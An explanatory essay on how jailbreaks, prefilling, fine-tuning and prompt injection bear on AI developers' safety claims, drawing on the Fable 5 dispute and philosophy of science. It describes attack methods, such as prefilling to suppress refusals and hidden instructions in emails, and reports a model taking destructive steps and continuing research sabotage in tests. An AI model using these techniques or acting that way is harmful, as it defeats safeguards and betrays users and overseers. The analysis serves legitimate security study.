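# Do jailbreaks and privileged-access attacks count against a claim that an AI model is safe?

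## What is a safety claim, and what access can an attacker have?

A safety claim is a statement, explicit or implied, that an AI model or a product built on it will not cause or enable certain harms. Developers make such claims when they release a model, usually with test results, and outsiders then try to obtain the harmful outputs that the developer said it had guarded against. The developer's safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block harmful ones), rules about who gets access, and monitoring of how people use the service. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Developers and their critics agree that jailbreaks exist but disagree about what a given jailbreak proves.

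When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the model "safe for general use". The post reported that a bug bounty, which pays outside testers for successful attacks, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Shortly afterwards, a tester known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, his screenshots showed answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that he had not jailbroken its safety systems, because coaxing the model past its own refusals does not disable the classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects. It also said that some of the outputs had not come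 from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information.

That verdict on the outputs is Anthropic's own, and SecurityWeek cites no independent check of it. Even if it is entirely correct, Pliny would still have shown that the model's refusals can be bypassed, and Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks would still stand. Such disagreements have practical consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a different reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls three days after the release, and the company suspended the model for all users.

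### Three meanings of "safe"

In one sense, a model is safe if, when nobody is attacking it, it does what honest users ask without deceiving them, wrecking their files or pursuing aims that neither they nor the developer intended (misalignment). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with Fable 5, has a long chapter on this kind of safety. Its findings are mixed, and include that the underlying model sometimes takes reckless or destructive steps to finish a user's task, somewhat more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The chapter also covers willingness to help with misuse, so the developer's own headings do not fully separate the two meanings of safety.

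"Safe" can also mean that the model refuses harmful requests, even when someone works hard to change its answer. The system card's basic test gives the model harmful requests in seven languages and measures the share of answers that don't help with the harm. Fable 5 scored 96.94% with no system prompt (the instructions a product places before every conversation) and 98.51% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service. Without a system prompt, the model helped with roughly three in a hundred harmful requests even though the testers used no jailbreak, so a claim that it never assists with harm would have been false by Anthropic's own figures.

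The cost of an attack is a more informative measure of how well a model refuses under pressure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts to get such help.

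In the broadest sense, a safety claim means that serious harm remains unlikely given the whole product (model, classifiers, access rules and monitoring), so one leaked answer does not contradict it. Anthropic concedes in its launch post that probably nobody can prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its goal is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that the company can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

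"Safe for general use" must have this broadest meaning. Anthropic also offers the same model with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, but only to vetted partners. It would have no reason for that restriction if it thought the model was safe for everyone without those safeguards. Reporters can easily miss the distinction. Axios wrote in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the safeguards "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure", a claim that a single counterexample could refute. By the end of June, Anthropic was writing "safer" where its launch post had used "safe".

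The same model can get different results depending on which of these meanings is tested. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model behaviour from the testing company Gray Swan, gives a 5.7% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon will succeed. In ordinary tasks with no attacker, the model cheated in 8.0% of runs.

### How a chat model answers, and where the safeguards act

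A chat model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model returns only these probabilities, which *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) calls "prediction of the next token". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling settings such as temperature control how often the software picks a less probable token. The model receives the conversation as one continuous text, with markers between the user's part and the model's part.

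Safety training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. According to The Indian Express, developers usually show the system thousands of requests that it should not answer, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the desired responses, it learns to refuse similar ones. This gives the model a tendency to refuse by making the tokens of a refusal more probable, but an odd enough wording can make them less probable. The newspaper reports that researchers in Italy got past the controls of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry.

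Classifiers do not depend on the model's willingness to refuse, so an attacker who talks the model out of a refusal still has to get past them. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes two stages of cyber screening. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, on all traffic. Suspicious traffic goes to a separate language model, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, the less capable Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request. Monitoring adds a slower layer of defense. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and companies close the accounts of users who break their rules.

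An Anthropic spokesperson told The Indian Express that bypassing one safety layer "doesn't bypass the others". This holds as long as all the layers are running, which depends on the attacker's access.

### From a text box to the weights

Privileged access means more control than an ordinary user has. The table orders the levels by how much of the computation a person controls.

| Access | Who has it | Can the developer withdraw it? | Safeguards that still operate |
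|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | Anyone with an account | Yes, by closing the account or the service | All |
| Adversarial prompting | The same people, with more effort and often with automation | Yes, once the developer identifies the account | All, though the attacker is trying to get past them |
| Prefilling and control of sampling | Customers of services that offer these controls; anyone who runs the model on their own machines | Yes on its own service, by switching the feature off | On a hosted service, classifiers and monitoring; refusals weaken |
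| Fine-tuning service | Customers who may upload training examples | Yes, including the altered copy, which the developer hosts | Checks on the uploaded data, classifiers and monitoring, if the developer runs them; safety training may erode |
| Possession of the weights | Anyone, for an open-weight model; otherwise the developer, those it entrusts with them, and a thief | No, once a copy is out | Safety training, until the holder removes it |

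Ordinary and adversarial prompting need the same access to a model, but differ in the user's intent and effort. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write any text, read the replies and try again many times, but cannot see inside the model. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) assumes a user at a chat window who cannot even set the temperature.

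Small differences of this kind affect how much a test shows. According to Anthropic's system card, participants in the Fable 5 bug bounty had no access to the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, so they could not automate their attacks heavily. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block. The figure of 1,000 hours appears to come mainly from a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. That contest drew about 100,000 attempts, while a private one on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions.

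Prefilling means supplying the first words of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. Refusals usually come in those first words, so supplying a different opening can prevent them. The attacker doesn't need to be able to change the weights, and *Sockpuppetting* (2026) notes that several hosting companies and common programs for running models locally offer prefilling. Safety testers use it too. Outside evaluators gave Mythos 5 the record of a task in which it had apparently begun to sabotage research, and it continued the sabotage more often than earlier models did. Anthropic did not consider the result actively dangerous, partly because the evaluators had written the opening steps, not the model. That reasoning is fair if the question is what the model does on its own, but it would be weaker if customers could write such openings themselves.

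Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. When a developer sells this as a service, the customer uploads data and sees outputs but has no access to the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of access from that of an attacker who plants malicious examples in someone else's training data, and from direct access to the weights. The developer keeps a good deal of control, since it can inspect the uploads, keep its classifiers running and delete the altered copy. Safety training is the vulnerable safeguard, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals.

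Whoever holds a model's weights can read and change them directly. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall a downloaded file. The developer's classifiers and monitoring stay on its own servers, so they don't protect downloaded copies. Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that someone who hosts such a model wants to know that reasonable alignment is built in. But the holder can also remove that alignment, and The Indian Express reports that there is now a way to do so with very little effort.

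More access does not always mean more danger. A weak model without safeguards may be less useful to an attacker than a strong model whose safeguards fail once.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Definitions differ on what must fail for an attack to count as a jailbreak. In The Indian Express, jailbreaking typically means fooling a system into doing something it was trained not to do, so a single broken refusal is enough. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's definition, a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. That definition leaves open how many safeguards must fail, so Pliny and Anthropic could each have cited a reputable definition to support their position.

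Sources also set different thresholds for a universal jailbreak. A footnote in Anthropic's launch post requires that the jailbreak let the user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* sets a lower threshold, requiring only consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries. The article reports a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test. Both reports can be true, because a model that withstands one set of attacks may fall to another. A narrow jailbreak, by contrast, unblocks one specific behaviour and little else.

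In a prompt injection attack, a third party targets an honest user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads while working for that user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions to send out the company's internal messages. In some benchmarks, "direct prompt injection" means instructions from a malicious user, but "prompt injection" alone normally refers to the third-party kind. The developer cannot blame the user for a successful third-party injection, so it counts against the promise that the model will behave well towards honest users.

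An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. On a benchmark that Gray Swan ran, attackers had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Mythos 5 in one attempt and a 4.8% chance within a hundred. The chance of success also depends on the product around the model. When Mythos 5 operated a web browser, 29.7% of the prompt injections it encountered succeeded without extra safeguards, and 6.5% succeeded with the safeguards then in use. With an updated set of safeguards, none succeeded across 129 test scenarios.

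### Scope, threat model and intended use

The scope of a safety claim is the range of inputs, users, kinds of access and harms it covers. After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published a detailed scope for its cybersecurity classifiers. They should block ransomware and the development of exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break in) but allow debugging and patching. The scope excludes ordinary fraud. It also excludes techniques that make the model reveal its system prompt, because Anthropic already publishes those prompts.

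Pliny's posts had included what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, and under this list that part of his demonstration does not count. But the list appeared after the posts, and when a developer writes down a scope after an attack, readers may suspect that it chose the scope to exclude what the attack had achieved. In Anthropic's favour, the launch post had already listed the subjects that the new classifiers cover, which were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, but not psychological manipulation.

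A threat model is a description of the attacker's goal, access, skill and resources. Anthropic gives a short one in its system card, where it predicts that the cyber classifiers will withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", meaning people who attack systems to test them. A break by an amateur in an afternoon would disprove that prediction, but a break after a month of expert work would not. According to the next page, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a few hours to build a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably complete whole tasks. Whether the classifiers withstood the experts depends on whether the prediction covered single answers or only complete attacks, which is unclear from Anthropic's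 sentence.

Intended use is what the developer says the product is for. A manufacturer can often answer a complaint by pointing out that the buyer used the product for something else, but this defense fails when the claim is about misuse. Anthropic wrote at launch that its safeguards must stand up to "sustained and sophisticated attempts to bypass them", and such attempts are by definition outside the intended use.

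## When does a harmful output refute a safety claim?

A single counterexample refutes a universal statement, but only if the statement covers it. A black swan refutes "all swans are white", while a black goose does not. In the same way, a harmful output refutes a safety claim only if the claim ruled out that kind of output, from that system, for an attacker with that kind of access. Developers seldom word their claims precisely enough for anyone to check this. A fully stated claim would look something like this:

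*For every attack that uses access A and costs at most effort B, the probability that system S produces an output in harm class H is at most p.*

In symbols, the claim is that Pr[S(a) ∈ H] ≤ p for every attack a within A and B. The system S may be the model alone or the whole product, with its classifiers and monitoring. A is the attacker's level of access, such as typed prompts or prefilling. B is a limit on the attacker's resources, such as attempts, hours of work, money or skill. H is the set of outputs that count as harmful, such as usable instructions for a chemical weapon. The claim needs a probability because the software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

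### What one output can prove

Because the claim covers every attack, one attack refutes it if that attack succeeds at a rate above p. A single harmful output refutes the claim only when p is zero, meaning the developer claims that no attack ever works. If the developer claims instead that no attack works more than one time in a thousand, a single success is compatible with the claim.

To refute a claim with p above zero, a tester has to repeat the attack. Suppose the claimed limit is 0.1% and one technique succeeds twice in ten runs. If the claim were true, that would happen in fewer than one in 20,000 sets of ten runs, so the claim is almost certainly false. But this reasoning works only if the tester also reports the failures. A thousand attempts with a 0.1% chance each should produce about one success, and a screenshot of that success looks the same as one of an attack that works every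 time.

The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar requirement for rejecting scientific theories. In "Falsifiability", a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that scientists should reject a theory once they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and that a few stray observations are not enough. They describe the effect in a hypothesis that others can test. For a jailbreak, that hypothesis might be "this technique gets answers about explosives in most attempts". Popper could ignore an event that nobody can repeat because he was concerned with general laws, but a developer can't always do so. A single leak of a complete weapon design is consistent with p = 0.001 and could still be a disaster, which is a reason to demand a much smaller p for the worst harms.

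It also takes many failed attempts to support a small p. An attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time will fail in all of 2,000 runs about 13.5% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more at 95% confidence. Even then, the result holds only for the attack tested, while the claim covers every attack within A and B, including those nobody has thought of yet. The 2,000 submissions to the private contest on Fable 5 were presumably many different attacks, not repeated runs of the best one.

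Some statements that sound like safety claims are reports of a test. For example, Anthropic said that its bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. That statement describes what happened before the launch, so no later jailbreak can make it false. Readers will naturally infer that other people would also need a long time, and a later jailbreak can refute that inference. The dispute is then about whether the company's wording invited the inference.

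### Three outputs and four wordings

Suppose three people each get one answer that everyone agrees is harmful. The first types prompts into the hosted product for two hours until a jailbreak works. The second prefills the answer through the developer's API. The third uploads examples to the developer's own fine-tuning service and then asks the altered copy. The table compares these outputs with four wordings of the safety claim.

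| Wording of the claim | Jailbreak by typed prompts | Prefilled answer | Answer from a fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model never gives a harmful answer." | Refutes it | Refutes it | Refutes it if the altered copy is still "the model" |
| "Nobody who can only type prompts will get a harmful answer within ten hours." | Refutes it | Outside A | Outside A, and perhaps outside S |
| "Whatever feature of our service a customer uses, each attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer." | Covered, but one output is not enough | Covered, but one output is not enough | Covered, but one output is not enough |
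| "The model is safe when used as intended." | Depends on what "intended" means | Depends on what "intended" means | Depends on what "intended" means |

The easiest claim to refute is that the model never gives a harmful answer, and Anthropic's own refusal tests had already refuted it for Fable 5.

Two of the three outputs don't refute the claim about typed prompts, but only because the claim doesn't cover prefilling or fine-tuning. Popper argues more generally that a theory only rules out certain observations, and doesn't imply that the others will occur. So a developer who answers that an attack was out of scope defends the claim, but also concedes that it gives no assurance about attacks of that kind. If the developer sells prefilling, its customers may have assumed that the claim covered it.

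The 0.1% claim covers the most access and is the hardest to refute with a single example. It is still easy to test, because a few more runs of each attack would probably be enough. Nobody can say how to test the claim about intended use until the developer says which uses it intends.

Real disputes often concern several parameters at once. In Anthropic's reply to Pliny the Liberator, the points about another model and about the classifiers concern S, and the point about public information concerns H. Each point could be true or false regardless of the others, and a critic would need different evidence against each.

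### Retries and the cost of an attack

A limit on the success rate of one attempt means little without a limit on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. That chance rises to about 63% after 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and over 99% after 5,000. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that its product blocks 99.9% of attacks, even though someone who automated thousands of attempts would probably get through. To keep the total risk over 1,000 attempts at 0.1%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in a million.

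Attempts are not always independent. Gray Swan's figures for successful prompt injection against Mythos 5 were 0.1% for one attempt and 4.8% within a hundred, about half of what the formula predicts. Rounding could explain the whole gap, because a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9%. The successes may also have been concentrated in a few weak spots, so that a target that had resisted ten attempts was more likely than average to resist the next ninety. Human attackers can do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from their failures. The developer can reduce the number of attempts by closing the accounts of users who keep trying, which is one reason a safety claim may be true of a monitored product but false of the bare model.

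Some researchers doubt that making attacks take more effort should count as safety at all. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke seven published defenses for image classifiers, a defense is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is surely right about ten seconds, but it is less convincing when the time needed rises from an afternoon to several months, or when each extra attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. Anthropic's stated goal for Fable 5 was difficulty of this second kind. A developer who relies on attacks being difficult should state how much effort the safety claim assumes, so that readers can judge whether it would stop anyone.

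The first attacker may also need far more effort than those who follow. An expert may need a week to find a jailbreak that others can copy from a web page in a minute. If B describes only the effort of discovery, the claim can stay true while the product becomes easy to misuse. To assess real harm, it is more useful to measure how much effort an attack takes once it is public and how long the developer needs to block it.

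### Which assumption failed?

Even with every parameter filled in, a developer can keep the claim and dispute the evidence. This is a general feature of testing, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of it in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself, because deriving a prediction from it also requires other theories, including the ones that explain how the instruments work. If the hypothesis T and the assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but the experiment does not show which.

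Duhem's example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that in polarized light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two beams arranged in a particular way would produce alternating light and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's hypothesis if they measured brightness by potential energy instead.

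A safety claim depends on similar assumptions. "The product is safe" implies "this conversation will contain no usable weapon instructions" only if the classifiers were running, the answer came from the product in question, and whoever judged the answer could tell usable instructions from plausible nonsense. When a harmful output appears, the developer can keep the claim and reject one of these assumptions. Sometimes the developer will be right, for example if a screenshot came from a different model and so is no evidence about Fable 5.

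The same difficulty affects tests that a model passes. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the regulation of AI evaluations, lists assumptions that must hold before a good result justifies confidence. For example, evaluators must have covered the range of dangerous abilities and drawn out what the model can really do. The paper also notes that evaluators can use fine-tuning and versions of a model without safety training, while the public has only a monitored API. For harms that a model might cause on its own initiative, the paper finds it unclear how anyone could justify assuming that evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. A good result, like a bad one, therefore tests a safety claim only together with its assumptions.

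The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further than Duhem. He argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that experience tests the whole of our knowledge at once. Our statements about the world, he wrote, "face the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body". We can hold any statement true whatever happens if we change enough of our other beliefs, even if we have to plead hallucination or revise the laws of logic. Conversely, no statement is immune to revision. On this view, a developer could defend "our model is safe" against any evidence.

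That would make safety claims impossible to refute, but it does not follow from Duhem's argument. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem denied only that an experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis, and did not hold that one can always save a hypothesis by changing something else. The philosopher Gillies likewise distinguishes Duhem's thesis from Quine's, although people often combine them as "the Duhem-Quine thesis". According to the editors of a reprint of Duhem, the philosopher Larry Laudan thinks that such arguments are either true and harmless or dramatic and false.

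In practice, however, Quine notes that people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible, so an observation that contradicts "there are brick houses on Elm Street" will normally lead them to give up that statement and not their physics. A claim that no user of a named product can get a certain kind of answer in ten hours resembles the statement about Elm Street. If several people get such an answer in two hours and others repeat the result, there is little to reject except the claim itself. "Our model is safe" is much less closely tied to any particular observation and much easier to defend.

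### "Used as intended"

The assumption that people used the product as intended can turn a claim about the world into a definition. Duhem discusses an example from physics, the law that a heavy body falling freely has constant acceleration. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy had argued that no experiment can contradict this law, because physicists use "falling freely" to mean falling with constant acceleration. If somebody found a body whose acceleration varied, physicists would conclude that it was not falling freely.

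Duhem replied that "free fall" has two meanings. In common speech, it is a fall that no obstacle hinders. In the theory, it is a fall with constant acceleration, and the theory is useful only because these two meanings very nearly coincide. If a careful measurement shows that they don't, physicists can either change the theory or decide that something such as air resistance hindered the fall and add a correction for it. The correction is legitimate because it gives a more detailed account that matches what the experimenters found. Physicists can also check for air without first looking at the acceleration.

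"Intended use" has the same two meanings. It commonly means what the developer sells the product for, such as writing software or summarising documents. After an incident it can come to mean any use that does not end in harm, which makes "safe when used as intended" true of every product, even a dangerous one. The test for telling them apart is whether an outsider could decide that a use was unintended without knowing its result. A rule that customers may not upload examples of weapon instructions passes because someone can check the uploads, but a statement that the company did not intend the model to be jailbroken fails.

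### Restrictions before and after an attack

Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory, so he looked for rules about when they should. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) holds that a good theory rules things out, and the more it rules out the better. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight by a certain amount, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse might have shown no bending. Astrologers avoided this risk by making their predictions so vague that hardly anything could contradict them. When a testable theory fails, its supporters can add an assumption or reinterpret the theory, but Popper objects that this destroys or at least lowers its scientific status.

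*Falsifiability* lists the main ways to rescue a theory from refutation, most of which are familiar from arguments about AI. Supporters can add a special assumption, change a definition, question the experimenter's reliability, or doubt the theorist's competence. Popper proposes a rule for each. An added assumption must make the theory more testable, or at least no less so. Anyone who changes a definition must re-examine the theory as if it were new. Anyone who rejects a repeatable experiment must produce a counter-experiment. By this last rule, a developer who doubts a jailbreak report should rerun the attack and publish the result, because suspicion of the tester's motives does not answer the report.

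Timing also matters. Lakatos (1970), in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, quotes Popper's demand that the criteria of refutation "have to be laid down beforehand". Together, these rules mean that a developer may restrict a safety claim only if it states the restriction before the attack and what remains of the claim is still testable. "This claim covers typed prompts only" is acceptable if it was in the launch announcement. "This claim covers only users who respect our policy" fails no matter when the developer published it, because a claim about misuse would then rule nothing out.

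Even an acceptable restriction makes a safety claim narrower, and on Popper's view a narrower claim is worth less because it rules out less. A developer who restricts a claim honestly is entitled to be judged by the restricted version, but not to the confidence people would place in the broad one.

A developer that restricts its safety claim after an attack has in effect made a new claim. That is honest if the developer admits that the old claim was false or was never clear. Anthropic's detailed scope for its cybersecurity classifiers is therefore a fair standard for later jailbreaks, but the launch post is the standard for Pliny's earlier screenshots.

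The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's rules were too strict in one respect, because some of the best rescues of scientific theories came after the contrary evidence. When astronomers found that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. The philosopher Worrall points out that they introduced the planet specifically to remove the conflict, but that it also added to the theory's content. Astronomers could point a telescope at the predicted position, and they found Neptune there.

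Lakatos therefore judges a series of theories rather than a single theory (*Science as Successful Prediction*, 1970, excerpts from the same paper). A series is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. He especially criticises rescues that only reinterpret words and reduce the theory's content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), his favourite example of a degenerating series was Marxism, whose supporters explained each failed prediction with an assumption made up afterwards.

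A developer whose model has given harmful answers to customers who prefilled them might reply that prefilling caused the failure. If so, the same requests should not produce harmful answers without prefilling, and the problem should largely disappear once the developer switches the feature off or trains the model to recover from a bad opening. If outsiders confirm this, the reply has added to what people know about the model. If the developer instead replies that prefilling was not an intended use, that reply has no further consequences that anyone could check. Lakatos would count the first reply as progress even though it came after the attack, but it does not make the original safety claim true if that claim covered prefilling.

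A counterexample can also show how to improve a claim. The encyclopedia describes Lakatos's dialogue about Euler's theorem that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always two. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student proposes a solid cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which the sum is 4. Another student wants to scrap the theorem. The teacher accepts the criticism but sees no reason to give up the proof, since they may still learn something from it. Mathematicians can, for example, restrict the theorem to solids without a cavity. Anyone can check for a cavity without doing the sum, so this restriction does not make the theorem true by definition.

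Lakatos defended astronomers who kept Newton's theory for decades, even though it did not fit Mercury's orbit, because they had nothing better until Einstein. A company can reasonably persist in the same way with a line of research, such as the idea that several layers of safeguards will make misuse rare. But this defense does not extend to a safety claim about a particular product, because customers and governments rely on that claim now and don't need a better theory of AI safety to conclude that it is false.

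### How security researchers state their claims

Cryptographers have met this standard for decades by defining security as a game with fixed rules. In the usual definition of security against a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker may request encryptions of any messages. They then submit two messages of equal length, receive the encryption of one chosen at random, and guess which one was encrypted. Blind guessing is right half the time. A scheme meets the definition if no attacker with limited computing time and a limited number of requests can do more than slightly better, so that |Pr[correct guess] − ½| ≤ ε for some tiny ε.

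This definition contains every parameter of a safety claim. A corresponds to the kinds of request the attacker may make, B to the limits on time and requests, H to a correct guess, and p to ε. The stronger definition, security against a chosen-ciphertext attack, differs mainly in A, because the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any encrypted message except the one in question.

Some schemes meet the weaker definition but fail the stronger one. If a scheme encrypts each bit of a message separately by combining it with a secret bit, an attacker can flip one bit of the encrypted message, ask for the decryption of the result, and recognise the original. This attack does not refute a claim of chosen-plaintext security, but cryptographers do not dismiss it as unfair. It shows that engineers should not use the scheme on its own where outsiders can submit encrypted messages and learn something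 about how they decrypt. Other parts of computer security draw similar boundaries. Bug bounties list findings that they exclude, and software companies often do not count something as a flaw if only an administrator could do it.

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI system misclassify them, adopted the same habit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defense to state a precise threat model that covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They also want testers to have access to the full defense and to use adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defense. They warn that mistakes on these points can completely invalidate a robustness claim.

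*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, gives an example of a claim that follows this advice. The claim is that a defense resists an attacker who can see inside the model and who changes an image by less than 1.5 in the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A mislabeled image at a distance of 1.4 may refute this claim, but one at 1.6 does not, however bad the error. According to the survey, a fair attacker must keep exactly to the stated threat model.

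But the survey's example also limits the attacker to certain methods of searching for the altered image, and this restriction is harder to justify. If somebody finds a suitable image at a distance of 1.4 by a different method, the weakness is just as real, and a criminal would not keep to the methods the defender expected. A defender can often enforce limits on access, which describe the attacker's situation, but limits on method usually describe only what the defender happened to test.

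### Precise but unrealistic threat models

A developer can satisfy Popper's test with a useless claim. For example, "No attacker who gets a single attempt, knows nothing about our safeguards and writes only in English will succeed" is precise and testable, and the developer can publish it in advance, but real attackers don't have to accept those limits.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised this objection against much of the research on adversarial examples in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They compare a threat model to the rules of a game, and argue that anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. Researchers may consider future threats, but should lean towards real-world cases. A rough outline of a real system and its likely attackers would be enough, and they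 consider an honest attempt at one the bare minimum. The limit on pixel changes, for example, doesn't apply to somebody trying to get a banned picture past a filter, who can crop it, add a border or change its colours, and has no reason to keep every pixel close to the original.

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. Their checklist requires a defense justified on security grounds to have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likewise rejects unrealistic constraints on the attacker, and holds that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker send queries and know the model's architecture and training algorithm. A developer can still keep the weights secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key secret, but should not rely on attackers' ignorance of how the safeguards work.

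Chat models often have the opposite problem, which is that nobody has set any limits. *Position* (2025) argues that language models have made the problems of adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task for researchers to secure, and they often consider attackers who may write any prompt or even fine-tune the model. Almost any model will fail under a threat model that broad, so failure does not help distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. H is also much vaguer than in cryptography, where everyone can agree on whether the attacker guessed correctly. Experts have to judge whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon, and they can disagree.

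One response is to divide the problem into smaller parts that researchers can define and measure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defends this approach but acknowledges the objection that it may widen the gap between academic research and real threats. Real products filter inputs and outputs and monitor users, which a study of the bare model leaves out. Many future threats will also come from applications that nobody has defined yet. This objection is close to Gilmer's and also applies to developers' claims. A narrow claim about one kind of harm and one kind of access is easier to test, but the developer still has to explain why attackers would stay within those limits.

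For a hosted product, whether an attack is realistic depends partly on what access the developer offers. A developer that does not offer prefilling can reasonably leave it out of a claim about its service, because outsiders cannot use it there. If the developer sells prefilling to every customer, it cannot call a prefilling attacker unrealistic. It can still leave prefilling out of the claim, but the claim then covers less than the product it sells.

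## What do developers put inside and outside their claims?

Developers rarely publish a safety claim that states the access, effort, harm and probability it covers. They are often most explicit about scope in their bug bounty rules, because a company that pays for successful attacks has to decide in advance which ones count. Those rules show which failures the company is willing to handle one report at a time, but they don't define what it claims about its models. Developers also set limits on what they cover in safety frameworks, system cards and usage policies.

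### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI has run a bug bounty for security flaws since 2023. As of November 2025, it put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless a tester could also show a direct effect on the security of one of its services. Excluded findings include jailbreaks, getting the model to explain how to do bad things, and getting it to write malicious code. OpenAI says these are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly, and that solving them often takes substantial research. It asks people to report them on a different form and doesn't pay rewards for these reports.

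In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but aren't conventional security flaws. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web. A tester can earn a reward by showing that an attacker's text makes a victim's agent leak private information at least half the time. OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, along with "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or information that anyone can easily find with a search engine.

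OpenAI may make exceptions for a flaw that leads directly to harm and that it could fix with a definite step. A very harmful flaw could therefore fail to qualify because nobody knows how to fix it.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programmes but pays for one kind in a private biology programme. In July 2026, it doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge, compared with a maximum of $20,000 in its security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants to the private programme need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

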